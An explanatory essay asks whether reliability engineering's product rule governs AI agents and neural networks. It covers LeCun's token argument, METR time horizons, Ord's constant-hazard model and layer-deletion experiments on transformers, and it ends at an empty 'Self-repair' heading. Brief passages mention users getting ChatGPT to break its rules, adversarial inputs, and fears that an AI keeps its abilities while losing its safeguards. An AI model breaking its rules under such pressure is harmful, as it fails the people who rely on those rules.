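# Failure in AI systems: does the reliability engineer's product rule apply, or must failure be redefined?

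## What reliability engineers mean by failure, and why reliabilities multiply

Reliability engineers estimate how likely a system is to keep performing its function, and look for ways to raise that likelihood. The field took shape in the mid-twentieth century around aircraft, missiles and military electronics. One of its oldest results is that when a system needs every one of its parts, the parts' reliabilities multiply, so the system fails more often than any single part does. Engineers call this the product rule, or Lusser's law.

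Some researchers apply the rule to artificial intelligence (AI), especially to agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks over many steps, using tools and acting on the results. Others reject the comparison. Some of them argue that neural networks lose performance gradually and seldom break outright. Others would keep the engineers' methods but redefine failure, and still others point to accidents in which no part failed.

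The disagreement matters to anyone deciding whether to rely on an AI system. Suppose a company finds that an agent completes 90% of its ten-step bookkeeping jobs. By the product rule, it would complete about 35% of hundred-step jobs, since each consists of ten stretches of ten steps and 0.9 to the tenth power is 0.35. The company would then want a person checking the work along the way. But if the agent catches and repairs most of its own mistakes, the true figure could be much higher, and a company that trusted the rule would turn down a useful tool. Neither figure covers the case where the agent carries out every step as instructed but pays the wrong supplier because the instructions were wrong.

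### Reliability, and the difference between a fault and a failure

Reliability is the probability that a system performs its required function for a stated time under stated conditions. Carhart (1952), in *Reliability in Guided Missile Systems*, gave essentially this definition to a meeting of American aeronautical engineers, and it has changed little since. The same system can have a different reliability under different conditions. By Carhart's figures, 75 to 80% of the V-2 rockets that German crews fired at London and Antwerp worked, but only 32 of the 68 captured V-2s that American crews later fired at White Sands (47%) did.

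The required function must also be defined precisely, because whether a component has failed depends on the requirement as much as on the hardware. Carhart's example is a rocket motor. Thrust varies continuously, and no two motors deliver exactly the same amount, so the engineer sets limits and counts a motor as a failure if its thrust goes outside them at any point in the burn. If the engineer narrows the limits, reliability falls, even though the motors haven't changed.

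*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes between failures, errors and faults in computing systems. A failure is an event in which a system stops delivering the service it should. An error is a wrong internal state or intermediate output, which may or may not lead to a failure. A fault is the defect that causes the error.

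If a recipe card says "tablespoon" of salt where it should say "teaspoon", the mistake on the card is a fault. It has no effect until somebody bakes from the card and makes over-salted batter, which is an error. A failure occurs only if the salty cake is served to the guests, so there is no failure if the cook tastes the batter, throws it out and starts again. Avižienis and colleagues stress that many errors never cause a failure. They also count it as a failure when a system meets its specification but the specification was inadequate. For example, a walnut cake made exactly to the recipe is a failure if a guest has a nut allergy and nobody told the cook.

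### Where the product rule came from

The product rule came from the German missile programmes of the Second World War, though its history is muddled. The Department of Defense's *Electronic Reliability Design Handbook* (1998) traces it to Erich Pieruschka, who reasoned that if one element survives with probability 1/x, then n identical elements all survive with probability (1/x)ⁿ. The general formula is named after Robert Lusser, who worked on testing the V-1 flying bomb and joined the US Army's Redstone Arsenal after the war, according to GlobalSpec's *Reliability Engineering Handbook, Volume 1*.

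Høyland and Rausand (1994), in *A brief history of reliability*, credit Lusser with the derivation itself. They repeat a post-war report that the first ten V-1s all exploded on the pad or came down early in the English Channel, despite high-quality parts. They call Lusser a mathematician whom the team brought in as a consultant, whereas The American Spectator's *Lusser's Law* more accurately calls him an aircraft designer. The handbook and the textbook both say Wernher von Braun led the V-1 team, which is also doubtful because his project was the V-2. The safest reading is that Pieruschka supplied the mathematics, and Lusser supplied the name and much of the advocacy.

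According to Bazovsky's account, retold in a textbook footnote on Technocrazed, the missile's designers made two wrong guesses before arriving at the product rule. They first assumed the missile was as reliable as its weakest part, which proved too optimistic. They then tried the average of the parts' reliabilities, which was even less accurate.

### Deriving the rule

A series system is one that works only if every one of its components works. Write R₁ for the probability that component 1 works for the whole mission, R₂ for component 2, and so on up to Rₙ. The probability that components 1 and 2 both work is the probability that component 1 works, times the probability that component 2 works *given that* component 1 does. That much holds for any two events. If the components fail independently, the state of component 1 carries no information about component 2, so the "given that" drops out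 and the result is R₁ × R₂. Bringing in the remaining components the same way gives

R = R₁ × R₂ × … × Rₙ

If a system needs all ten of its components to work and each is 95% reliable, the system's reliability is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Raising each component to 99% gives about 90%, but reliability still falls as components are added. It is just above one half with 68 components and just below with 69. Carhart did the same calculation for missiles built from 99% reliable components and got 60% for 50 components and 5% for 300.

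Every factor in the product is at most 1, so adding a component can never raise the system's reliability. The system can be no more reliable than its weakest component, and it is less reliable whenever any other component is imperfect, because on some missions the weakest part works and a stronger one fails. A system with one part at 95% and another at 80% works 76% of the time. The designers' first guess would have been 80%, the reliability of the weakest part, and their second 87.5%, the average of the two. In the system of ten 95% components, making one component perfect would raise the system's reliability only from 60% to 63%.

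Designers usually start with a target for the whole system and work out how reliable each component must be. Carhart took as his target for a missile the 5% abort rate that air forces tolerated in piloted aircraft. A missile with five major components would meet it if each failed 1% of the time, but with 50 components, each could fail only 0.1% of the time.

### Series and parallel

Engineers draw these arrangements as block diagrams. For a series system, picture boxes A, B and C on a single wire running from left to right. If any box goes dead, no current gets across. For a parallel system, the wire splits into three branches with one box on each, and the branches join again on the far side. Current gets across as long as one branch is whole. A parallel system fails only when all its components fail, so here it is the probabilities of failure that multiply. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers'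 *ETL 1110-2-560* gives the formula for independent components:

R = 1 − (1 − R₁) × (1 − R₂) × … × (1 − Rₙ)

In Carhart's example, a missile guidance system with a reliability of 75% fails one time in four. If the missile carries two such systems, either of which can steer it, both fail one time in sixteen, so the pair is 94% reliable without any improvement to the individual systems. Carhart added that whatever switches between them must also be reliable. In intermediate arrangements, a system needs some number r of its n components to work.

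NASA's Saturn I rocket had eight engines in its first stage and could keep flying if one failed. On the sixth flight, a gear box malfunctioned and an engine went out. *Reliability of the Saturn Class Vehicles* (Rees, 1965) reports that the rocket still reached its proper orbit because sensors triggered the engine's cut-off and the guidance system corrected the path. The mission therefore succeeded despite the failure of a component.

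Rees also described how engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center had argued about whether calculated reliabilities meant anything. A contractor assessing the Saturn I first used generic figures for its electronic parts, and the engineers objected that the actual parts had much better records. The final study, completed before the first flight, estimated the one-stage version's reliability at about 0.766. By July 1965, all nine launches had succeeded. If each launch had a 0.766 chance of success, nine straight successes would happen about one time in eleven. This is weak evidence that the estimate was too low, because the estimate covered only the one-stage version. Rees also warned that nine successes out of nine did not prove perfect reliability. Although the product rule is exact arithmetic, any errors in the component figures carry through to its result.

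### Hazard rate

The formulas above treat the mission as a single block of time. To follow how the danger changes along the way, engineers use the hazard rate: the chance of failing in the next moment, or the next step, given no failure so far. IEEE's *Hazard Function* writes it as

h(t) = f(t) / [1 − F(t)]

where f(t) is the probability density of failure at time t and F(t) is the probability that failure has already happened by then. Integrating the hazard from zero to t gives the cumulative hazard H(t), and the probability of surviving to time t is S(t) = exp(−H(t)). If the hazard is a constant λ, then H(t) = λt and S(t) = e^(−λt). This is exponential decay. Survival halves over every stretch of length 0.693/λ, however long the system has already run.

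*Risk, Failure Probability, and Failure Rate* (Adams, 2017) uses the example of land in a 100-year floodplain. If floods occur at a constant rate of one per hundred years, the chance of ten years without a flood is e^(−0.1), or about 90%. Nine years without a flood don't change the chance of one in the tenth, because the model assumes that the rate stays constant regardless of past floods.

A constant hazard gives the product rule again when time is counted in steps instead of years. If each step has a 1% chance of failure, 0.99ⁿ of runs survive n steps, and half have failed by step 69. But the hazard can also rise or fall, as the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers notes. It rises when a bearing wears out, and it falls when early use weeds out the defective units. If the hazard is falling, extrapolating the early failure rate predicts too many later failures.

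### What the rule takes for granted

Høyland and Rausand remark that the product rule is valid only under special assumptions. In the handbook of NIST, the US standards institute, *How can you evaluate reliability from the "bottom-up"* states two of them for its series model: components are independent, and the system fails as soon as any component does. The full list has five assumptions.

1. Each component either works or fails. Carhart's thrust limits force a continuous quantity into this form. Avižienis and colleagues also allow for degraded modes, in which a system still offers part of its service.
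2. The system needs all of its components. The Saturn I did not need all of its engines, so anyone who put all eight into the product would have underrated it.
3. Failures are independent. Without this assumption the component figures fix only a range. Ten components at 95% that always fail together make a system that works 95% of the time; if no two of them ever fail on the same mission, the system works 50% of the time. The product rule's 60% lies between.
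4. A failure is final. NIST confines its models to components that nobody repairs. Whether a system fits that description depends partly on where the analyst draws its boundary: Avižienis and colleagues point out that repair becomes a form of fault tolerance once the system includes the people who do the repairing.
5. The engineer knows the required function in advance. A rocket motor has a thrust specification before anyone lights it. A request to "sort out the accounts" leaves much of the requirement unstated.

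The argument over AI is about which of these five conditions a given system meets, not about the multiplication. Which ones it meets depends on what the analyst counts as a component.

### Three things the rule could apply to in AI

Avižienis and colleagues describe every component as a system with its own components, down to whatever level the analyst chooses to treat as indivisible. In AI, an analyst might draw the boundaries between components at any of three levels.

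The lowest level is the inside of a neural network, which consists of simple computing units joined by numerical weights that training adjusts. Here a component is a unit or a weight, and the mission is to produce one acceptable output. If a network of a billion weights were a series system, a failure rate of about 0.7 per billion uses for each weight would reduce the network's chance of producing an acceptable output to one half. Tests that damage the network can show whether it has this structure, in which every weight must work.

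At the next level, the components are the steps of a task, where a step is a single action or intermediate output of an agent. The mission is to finish the task, and a component's reliability is the chance that the agent gets that step right. The bookkeeping example and the hazard rate per step both belong to this level. The assumptions most open to challenge are that a wrong step can't be corrected later and that steps fail independently even though one model produces all of them.

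The widest level is the deployed system, which includes the model and the data, software, tools, permissions and people it works with. Its components might include a document store, a payment interface or a clerk who approves transfers. This level is the closest to what missile engineers dealt with. Some components are in series, since no payment goes out if the payment interface is down, while others check each other. It is often harder to specify what the whole system must do, and for whom, than it is at the other two levels.

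A failure at one level of a system may be only an error at the next. A damaged weight may leave every output acceptable. A misread invoice total does no lasting damage if the agent checks the sum a step later. An agent that gets the whole job wrong may lose the company only time if the clerk reviews each payment before it goes out.

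## The case that the product rule governs AI agents

Researchers who apply the product rule to AI usually apply it to the steps of a task. They argue that a long task is a series system, in which the agent must get every step right, so its chance of finishing shrinks as the task grows. A step can be any size, but the best-known version of the argument uses the smallest, a single token, the word or piece of a word that a language model writes at a time.

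### LeCun's argument about tokens

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning and was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, when he left to build the company AMI Labs. He criticizes large language models (LLMs), the models behind most chatbots and agents. LLMs are autoregressive, meaning they produce one token, add it to the text so far, and predict the next one from the longer text.

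LeCun pictures every possible answer as a path through a branching tree, with the correct answers forming a smaller tree inside it. Let e be the probability that any one token takes the model out of the smaller tree. An answer of n tokens then stays correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

This is the product rule for n identical components. If e is one in a thousand, an answer of 100 tokens is correct about 90% of the time, one of 1,000 tokens 37% of the time, and one of 5,000 tokens less than 1% of the time. Better training lowers e, but halving e only doubles the length a model can write with the same chance of being correct. In *Objective-Driven AI*, slides for a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) concluded that autoregressive LLMs "are doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He wants a redesigned system that predicts the results of its possible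 actions and searches for a good sequence before it acts.

The Harvard slides give the formula without conditions, but in an interview the same year, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun called the independence of the errors "a very strong assumption". Fridman asked whether a model might drift back towards the truth, since most of its training text is presumably true. LeCun said no, arguing that developers can fine-tune a model on perhaps 80% of the questions people ask, but that the rest are too varied to cover. This explains why a model might go wrong on an unfamiliar question, but not why it couldn't correct a mistake on a familiar one.

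He still held the view in 2025. For a seminar at New York University that September, LeCun (2025) showed the same formula, now with the words "assuming independence of errors" above it, and PPC Land, a marketing news site, quotes the slide as still calling the problem unfixable without a redesign. LeCun (2026), in *World Models*, slides for a lecture at Brown University, advises anyone interested in human-level AI not to work on LLMs. His reasons there are mostly about messy real-world data and about planning. He argues that an agent built on an LLM goes straight from a situation to an action and cannot imagine the action's effects. In June he told a conference that better language models could be one path forward but "kind of a slow way", according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026). He clearly still thinks LLMs are the wrong route,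 but it is uncertain whether he would still base that view on the formula.

### Replies to the token argument

LeCun's caveat about independence is unnecessary. Let e₁ be the chance that the first token leaves the correct tree, e₂ the chance that the second leaves it given that the first did not, and so on. The probability that no token leaves is (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)…(1 − eₙ), whether or not the errors are independent. If every one of these chances stays above some fixed positive level, however small, the product shrinks towards zero at least exponentially as n grows. The argument instead requires that the risk per token not fade away as the answer grows, and that a model that leaves the correct tree be unable to return.

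Critics have attacked both, along with the size of e. Several of their replies appear in the forum post *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* and the comments under it. One commenter points out that many different outputs can be acceptable. A cook can explain a soup recipe in thousands of ways, and a surprising word rarely rules out all of them. The commenter is right, but LeCun's tree already contains every correct answer, so this means only that e is smaller than it looks.

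A related reply is that most tokens carry almost no risk. Another commenter in the same discussion expects an LLM to stay grammatical at any length, because its training text contains many small slips followed by correct sentences. The risk would then be concentrated in a few tokens, such as a date or the result of a sum. If an answer of 1,000 tokens has only ten places where the model could go wrong, with a 1% chance of error at each, the whole answer is right about 90% of the time. With a 1% risk at all 1,000 tokens, it would almost never be right. The product rule still applies, but to ten decisions instead of 1,000 tokens. Reliability then falls with length only to the extent that the extra text adds such decisions, so adding pleasantries would not lower it.

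The strongest objection to LeCun's formula is that a model can correct itself. LLMs often write out their reasoning before they answer, and a model can write down a wrong result, check it, and replace it. The probability of a wrong answer then rises and later falls, which can't happen under the formula. In Avižienis and colleagues' terms, a wrong token is an error, and only a wrong final answer is a failure. A defender of the formula could redefine e as the probability of a token from which the model never recovers. The algebra would still hold, but nobody could measure e by counting wrong tokens, and there would no longer be an obvious reason for e to stay the same from token to token.

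The defenders have an answer to this. Razied, whose summary of the argument the post quotes, describes a chatbot analysing a chess game. The model writes that a queen has been captured when it hasn't. Chess books don't contain such mistakes, so the model has seen few examples of how to carry on from one, and it treats its own false statement as fact. More mistakes follow. Razied thought that fixing this would take a collection of LLM mistakes and their corrections many times larger than the internet. In a test reported in the same discussion, GPT-4 played legal chess for about thirty moves and then offered three illegal ones, though one game by a 2023 model is little evidence about current systems. The mechanism is more interesting, because it gives a reason why errors might be hard to escape even for a model that can in principle revise what it wrote.

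### The engineering version

People who build automated workflows make the same argument about deployed systems, with larger steps. In *GraphFlow*, Morris, Valles and Hosseini Ghomi (2026) describe software from their company, MedFlow, that runs multi-step jobs from diagrams a person can review. They begin with the familiar calculation that if each of ten steps succeeds 90% of the time, the whole job succeeds 35% of the time.

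They also have a measured success rate to use in the calculation. In 2025, three clinics ran a prototype of the software once for each of 8,728 patients. A run counted as complete if a single call to the clinic's electronic health record system created an order. The call succeeded 8,473 times and failed 255 times, a success rate of 97.08%. If such calls failed independently, a job that needed five of them would succeed about 86% of the time, and a job that needed ten would succeed about 74% of the time.

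The 86% and 74% are calculations, since nobody observed a job with five or ten calls. The 97.08% measures how often calls to outside software succeed, not how well an AI model judges what to do. Morris and colleagues found that most of the failures came from problems such as a provider who lacked permission to place orders in a department, or a duplicated or deleted patient record. The figure still shows that an ordinary component of a deployed system can fail 3% of the time in normal use, before counting any mistakes in the model's choice of action. MedFlow offers a remedy for compounding errors, which is a reason for some caution about how it presents the problem.

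The breakdown by clinic also shows how much the independence assumption matters. One clinic had a success rate of 98.96%, another 100% on only 102 runs, and the third, part of a large organisation with complicated permissions, 88.90%. Applying the product rule to ten calls within each clinic gives 90%, 100% and 31%. Weighted by the number of runs, these average 79%, not 74%. The gap would widen if the same people caused the failures each time. A doctor without permission to place orders would fail at all ten calls, and if every failure were of that kind, a job with ten calls would succeed 97% of the time. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that shared causes and retries can push the true rate above or below their estimate.

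### How METR measures a time horizon

Both versions so far start from a guess about what one step is. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures whole tasks instead. It introduced its measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025), and Ord explains how it works in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025).

The researchers assembled 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning. They recorded how long people took to do each one, then ran AI agents on the same tasks and noted which attempts succeeded. Agents succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. For each agent, the researchers plotted its success rate against human time on a logarithmic scale and fitted an S-shaped curve. The point where the curve crosses 50% is the agent's time horizon. The curve has the form

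S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/T₅₀)^β)

where t is the time a person needs, T₅₀ is the 50% horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls away.

A 50% horizon of one hour means the agent succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person an hour, though the agent might finish in five minutes. METR uses 50% because it is the easiest level to estimate reliably, not because half is good enough for most work. The best agent in the study, which ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 59 minutes at 50% but only 15 minutes at 80%. The 50% horizon doubled about every seven months across successive models up to early 2025.

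The time a task takes a person is an imperfect measure of its difficulty for an AI model. Ord notes that AI models fail some spatial puzzles that people solve in seconds, while long stretches of rote arithmetic are easy for a machine. METR's tasks also leave out much of what makes real work awkward. A program can score all of them, they involve no other agents, and resources are seldom tight.

### Ord's constant-hazard model

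Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, asked why an agent with an eight-hour time horizon can't do a sixteen-hour task, which might be just two eight-hour tasks in a row. In May 2025 he proposed that an agent has a roughly constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human working time. In that case, doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing an eight-hour task would have a 25% chance of completing a sixteen-hour one.

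Under this model the 50% horizon is a half-life, as for a radioactive isotope. The horizon at any other success rate follows from the survival formula for a constant hazard, S(t) = e^(−λt), where λ is now the hazard per minute and t the length of the task. At the 50% horizon S(t) equals 0.5, so λ = −ln 0.5 / T₅₀. Now let T_q be the length at which the agent succeeds with probability q. Then e^(−λT_q) = q, which gives T_q = −ln q / λ. Substituting for λ,

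T_q = T₅₀ × ln q / ln 0.5

For an agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours, the 80% horizon is about 3.2 hours (10 × 0.322) and the 99% horizon is under 9 minutes (10 × 0.0145 hours). The table adds two more success rates and Ord's rounded estimates of how long after the 50% horizon each one reaches the same length, if horizons double every seven months.

| Required success rate | Horizon if T₅₀ is 10 hours | Delay behind the 50% horizon |
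|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.2 hours | about 1 year |
| 90% | 1.5 hours | about 2 years |
| 99% | 8.7 minutes | about 4 years |
| 99.9% | 52 seconds | about 6 years |

Under this model, a buyer who needs 99% reliability should give an agent with a 10-hour horizon only nine minutes of work at a time. A buyer who hears of the 10-hour horizon might otherwise give it a day's work.

Ord compared the model with METR's data. It predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which he considered close enough to METR's estimate of 15 minutes, given the noise. He also drew exponential curves over METR's results for six agents. Overall, they fitted about as well as METR's own curves, better for some agents and worse for others. He preferred his curve because it has one adjustable number, while METR's has two.

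The two curves barely differ on the tasks an agent usually completes, but they diverge on tasks far beyond its horizon. For a task ten times as long as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon, a curve of METR's form that passes through both of the model's horizons gives about a 9% chance of success, while Ord's gives 0.1%. METR's form also implies a hazard that falls late in a task. Good agreement on short tasks is therefore weak evidence that an agent's hazard is constant.

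Ord also pointed out that the 50% and 80% horizons had doubled at almost the same pace, every 212 and 213 days. A hazard that is constant throughout a task and halves every seven months would produce this. But in a later version of the essay, Ord added that halving the hazard at every point stretches a survival curve to twice its length, whatever its shape. The matching pace therefore suggests that newer agents have a lower risk of failure at every stage of a task, but it doesn't show that the risk is the same at every stage.

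#### Subtasks

Ord explains the pattern by proposing that long tasks consist of many subtasks, and that failing any one of them fails the whole task. He took this as indirect evidence that the agents of the time were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. His model doesn't require anyone to identify the subtasks, because the predicted success rate for an hour's work is the same whether it consists of six ten-minute pieces or one twenty-minute piece and forty one-minute pieces. This avoids the problem of deciding which tokens count as components, which LeCun's critics exploited.

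The evidence that random slips cause the exponential decline in success is thinner than the evidence for the decline itself. METR's success rates come from separate tasks of different lengths, and they don't show when a failed attempt went wrong. If an agent lacks a few skills entirely and longer tasks require more skills, its success rate could fall exponentially with task length even if it never made a random slip. Repeating the same task many times would distinguish the two explanations. An agent that slips at random would succeed on some attempts and fail on others, while an agent that lacks a necessary skill would fail every time.

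#### What Ord left open

Ord claimed only that something like a constant hazard roughly held on METR's tasks. He called the results "merely suggestive" and asked for a formal comparison of the two curves and for tests on other sets of tasks.

Ord was also struck by METR's figures for people, who succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant hazard, their success rate should have dropped to 25% at three hours and about 0.4% at twelve (Ord's essay gives 6%, an arithmetic slip), but at twelve hours it was still above 20%. People may be better at repairing their mistakes. Ord offered another explanation, that the figures pool people of different ability. Suppose nobody in a group repairs mistakes and each person has a constant hazard, but half the members have a half-life of one hour and half have a half-life of ten. The group's success rate falls to 50% at 2.6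 hours. If the group as a whole had a constant hazard, the rate would be 25% at 5.2 hours, but it is 36%, because by then most of the successes come from the stronger half.

The same thing can happen with a single agent if some tasks are harder per minute than others. The hazard can therefore appear to fall across a whole set of tasks even if it is constant within each task. To refute the subtask explanation, researchers would need to look within individual tasks.

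### What would count against it

The most direct evidence against the view would be that agents recover. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, proposes testing LeCun's formula against a two-state model in which an agent that goes off track has some chance of getting back at each later step. If the chance of going off track is e per step and the chance of getting back is r, the probability of being on track settles at r / (r + e), which is 91% when e is 1% and r is 10%. With no recovery, the agent would have a 37% chance of completing 100 steps and almost no chance of completing 1,000.

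Defenders of the product rule can reasonably reply that recovery has limits. An absorbing failure is one from which a run cannot recover, such as deleting the only copy of a file or paying a stranger. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps, corrects nearly all of its mistakes, and makes an unrecoverable one only once in 5,000 steps. It avoids absorbing failures in 82% of runs of 1,000 steps, but in only 14% of runs of 10,000. The chance of avoiding them still falls exponentially with the length of the run, but more slowly than if every mistake were unrecoverable. Evidence of recovery would refute the claim that every mistake counts, but refuting the product rule altogether would take evidence that absorbing failures are negligible over the lengths that matter, or become rarer as a run goes on.

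Dependence between steps would also count against it. An agent might misread its instructions in one run out of ten, get every step wrong in that run, and otherwise make no mistakes. Testing the steps one by one would show each to be 90% reliable, which predicts that the agent completes 35% of ten-step tasks. It would complete 90% of them, and 90% of hundred-step tasks too, because the hazard is all at the start and a run that gets past the first step is safe. In February 2026 Ord accepted, based on an analysis by Gus Hamilton, that agents' hazard rates probably fall as a task goes on. Dependence can also raise the hazard rate. If an agent loses track of its instructions as its notes pile up, a forecast from short tasks will be too optimistic.

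Finally, some tasks don't need every step to succeed. The Saturn I could lose an engine and still reach orbit, and an agent that looks up ten sources for a report may need only nine. If each lookup is 90% reliable and independent of the others, the agent finds all ten 35% of the time but at least nine 74% of the time. Designers can add this slack by having several agents vote or by checking each result. An agent typing a ten-digit account number has no slack unless something checks the number, because one wrong digit sends the money elsewhere or stops the payment.

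## The case that neural networks degrade instead of breaking

Neural networks have this kind of slack inside them, although nobody designs it in. Researchers can often delete a whole section of a trained language model and find that it predicts text nearly as well as before. Some people therefore reject the comparison with rockets and missiles. They argue that a network has few essential parts, so damage makes it somewhat worse without stopping it, which engineers call graceful degradation. But the evidence concerns the units and weights inside a network, and the people who cite it often want to draw conclusions about deployed systems, which is a much larger inference.

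### Reactors, rockets and airliners

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who expects advanced AI to kill everyone unless its builders solve problems they aren't on course to solve, compares such systems to nuclear reactors. In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, he argues that an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities roughly as broad as a person's, is "not passively safe" when it does a task big enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. A sponge is passively safe because it stays harmless if everybody ignores it, whereas a reactor core stays safe only as long as somebody maintains the design properties that prevent a meltdown.

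Yudkowsky's claim is about the safety of a whole system. He worries about an AI that keeps its abilities but loses whatever kept them harmless, much as a reactor with broken controls is dangerous because it keeps producing heat. Evidence that neural networks keep working when damaged therefore doesn't address his worry.

Quintin Pope (2023), in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, disputed two of Yudkowsky's other comparisons, with computer security and with rocket science. Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of doom at around 5%, listed changes people make to neural networks whose equivalents would wreck a rocket. They swap neighbouring layers, the successive blocks of computation in a network, and lose little performance. They stitch parts of different models together without retraining. They double a model's size, adjust nothing else, and usually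 get a model that works. Swapping a rocket's fuel tank with one of its fins would make the rocket fail immediately.

Doubling a model's size is weaker evidence of graceful degradation than swapping its layers, because the developer chooses the size before training and training fits every weight to it. A rocket firm could also double the fuel tank if it redesigned everything else around the new one. Only changes to a finished network can show whether it needs all its parts.

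Later in 2023, Nate Soares predicted in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* that anyone who could see in detail how a language model works would find all sorts of "coincidences and hacks". John David Pressman replied in a comment that Soares thinks of networks as fragile "in the same way that a Boeing 747 is fragile", so that removing a few parts would make them fail. Pressman was addressing Soares and mentioned Yudkowsky only in passing, though people sometimes quote the line against Yudkowsky.

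Pressman thinks networks are robust because they are continuous systems that work over a range of values, and because later parts correct for the loss of earlier ones. He had to explain some odd cases, such as the string "SolidGoldMagikarp", which made some GPT models behave bizarrely. His explanation is that the string was in the model's vocabulary but not in its training text, so the model received what amounted to random numbers. He called this "a normal software error". He also seems to accept part of the pessimists' case. He argues that contact with the world will correct a model's false beliefs about physics, but that there may be no similar correction for a distorted picture of what people value.

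### The counter-reply

Commenters on *I believe the security mindset is inappropriate for AI* make similar arguments. One claims that flipping a single bit will probably crash an ordinary program, while removing random weights does little to a large language model. Another replies that ChatGPT's lack of rigidity hasn't made it less prone to error, since its text is usually full of mistakes. This seems right to me as a matter of engineering, and the drawback is that a fluent wrong answer may go unnoticed, whereas a crash prompts somebody to look for the fault.

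The same discussion covers adversarial inputs, which someone chooses to cause a mistake. Developers can't fully protect even simple programs that read handwritten digits from them, and Go programs that beat the best human players lose to simple strategies that exploit gaps in their play. In his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini makes the more general point that a model can look well behaved on natural inputs, but people need it to behave well in the worst case.

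A network can tolerate random changes to its input and still fail when an attacker chooses the changes. For example, a unit might add up the 784 pixels of a small image, counting some positively and the others negatively. If each pixel changes by 0.1 in a random direction, the changes mostly cancel, and the total typically moves by 0.1 × √784, or 2.8. An attacker who knows the signs can change each pixel by the same 0.1 in the direction that raises the total. The total then rises by 0.1 × 784, or 78.4, which is 28 times as much.

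Pope accepts that clever users can get ChatGPT to break its rules, but replies that no opponent is attacking the training process. Attackers soon adapt to a security measure that blocks 99% of attacks, whereas a training method that produces good values 99% of the time doesn't get worse with use. He also points out that enough pain or exhaustion could make any moral person act badly, so it is unreasonable to demand perfect resistance. His point about training is fair, but a company that offers a model to the public still has to deal with attackers.

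### How information gets past a missing layer

Most current language models are transformers, which pass lists of numbers through a stack of layers. Write x for the numbers that enter a layer and f(x) for what the layer computes from them. In a plain chain the layer would hand on f(x) alone. A transformer layer hands on

x + f(x)

A residual connection carries a layer's input, x, around the layer unchanged. If a researcher deletes the layer, the next one still receives x and lacks only the deleted layer's contribution.

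With two layers, f₁ and then f₂, the output is x + f₁(x) + f₂(x + f₁(x)). Deleting the first leaves x + f₂(x). If f₁(x) is small compared with x, the second layer's input barely changes, so its contribution is almost the same as before. Swapping the two gives x + f₂(x) + f₁(x + f₂(x)), which still adds both layers' contributions to x, computed from slightly different inputs. In a plain chain, either change would give f₂ a kind of input it never received in training.

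Information can go through each layer or around it, so a stack of 24 layers has 2²⁴ routes, or nearly 17 million, and half of them avoid any given layer. This is somewhat like the parallel wiring in a block diagram, except that the branches do different work, so losing one usually reduces performance.

### Deleting and swapping layers

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) took four GPT-2 and four Pythia language models and deleted each layer in turn, or swapped it with its neighbour, without retraining. They then ran the altered models on text from a million-token collection and counted how often the most likely next token was the same as the original model's. The altered models kept 72 to 95% of the original predictions. Swaps did less harm than deletions in the middle layers, and models with more layers were less affected.

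Deleting or moving the first layer, however, was catastrophic, and the models then spread their predictions thinly over many tokens. Swapping the last two layers was about as bad in Pythia, but GPT-2 models mostly kept their predictions. Lad and colleagues think the first layer prepares the raw tokens for the rest of the network, which relies on it. On a reliability block diagram, the first layer would sit in series with the rest of the stack.

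More recent experiments on other models show the same unevenness. Many use perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 predicts as well, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* (2026) reports that removing any one of 21 of the 31 layers tested in LLaMA-2-7B raised perplexity by less than 0.5. *No Free Swap* (2026) reports that GPT-2-Medium kept 96.6% of its accuracy across six benchmarks after the removal of one well-chosen layer, but only 62.5% after the removal of the first layer.

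Losses grow faster when several layers go. *PIP* (2025), which presents a method for choosing which layers to remove, gives these perplexities for three sizes of an older model family, OPT:

| Share of layers removed | OPT-1.3B | OPT-2.7B | OPT-6.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9 | 15.2 | 13.2 |
| 12.5% | 20.4 | 19.5 | 15.6 |
| 21–22% | 38.7 | 25.0 | 19.8 |
| 29–31% | 98.9 | 44.6 | 35.3 |

Removing 12.5% of the layers raises the smallest model's perplexity by about 20%, while removing 29% multiplies it by almost six. Performance declines gradually at first and then steeply, and the largest of the three models degrades least.

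Those figures come from careful choices about what to remove. When *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* removed layers from Mistral at random, perplexity ranged from 8.7 to 134.7 over three attempts. Removing layers from the end gave a perplexity of 62 in Mistral and 2,467 in Qwen. The amount of damage is therefore a poor guide to the result unless one also knows where the damage occurred.

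Architecture also affects how well a model tolerates changes to its layers. Looped models run the same few layers several times, and *From Growing to Looping* (2026) found that swapping layers harmed them more than it harmed ordinary models. The paper also found that repeating a block of four middle layers, without further training, improved models' performance on some simple reasoning tasks. Adding parts to a series system can't improve it, so this result supports Pope, though only for middle layers.

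### Self-repair

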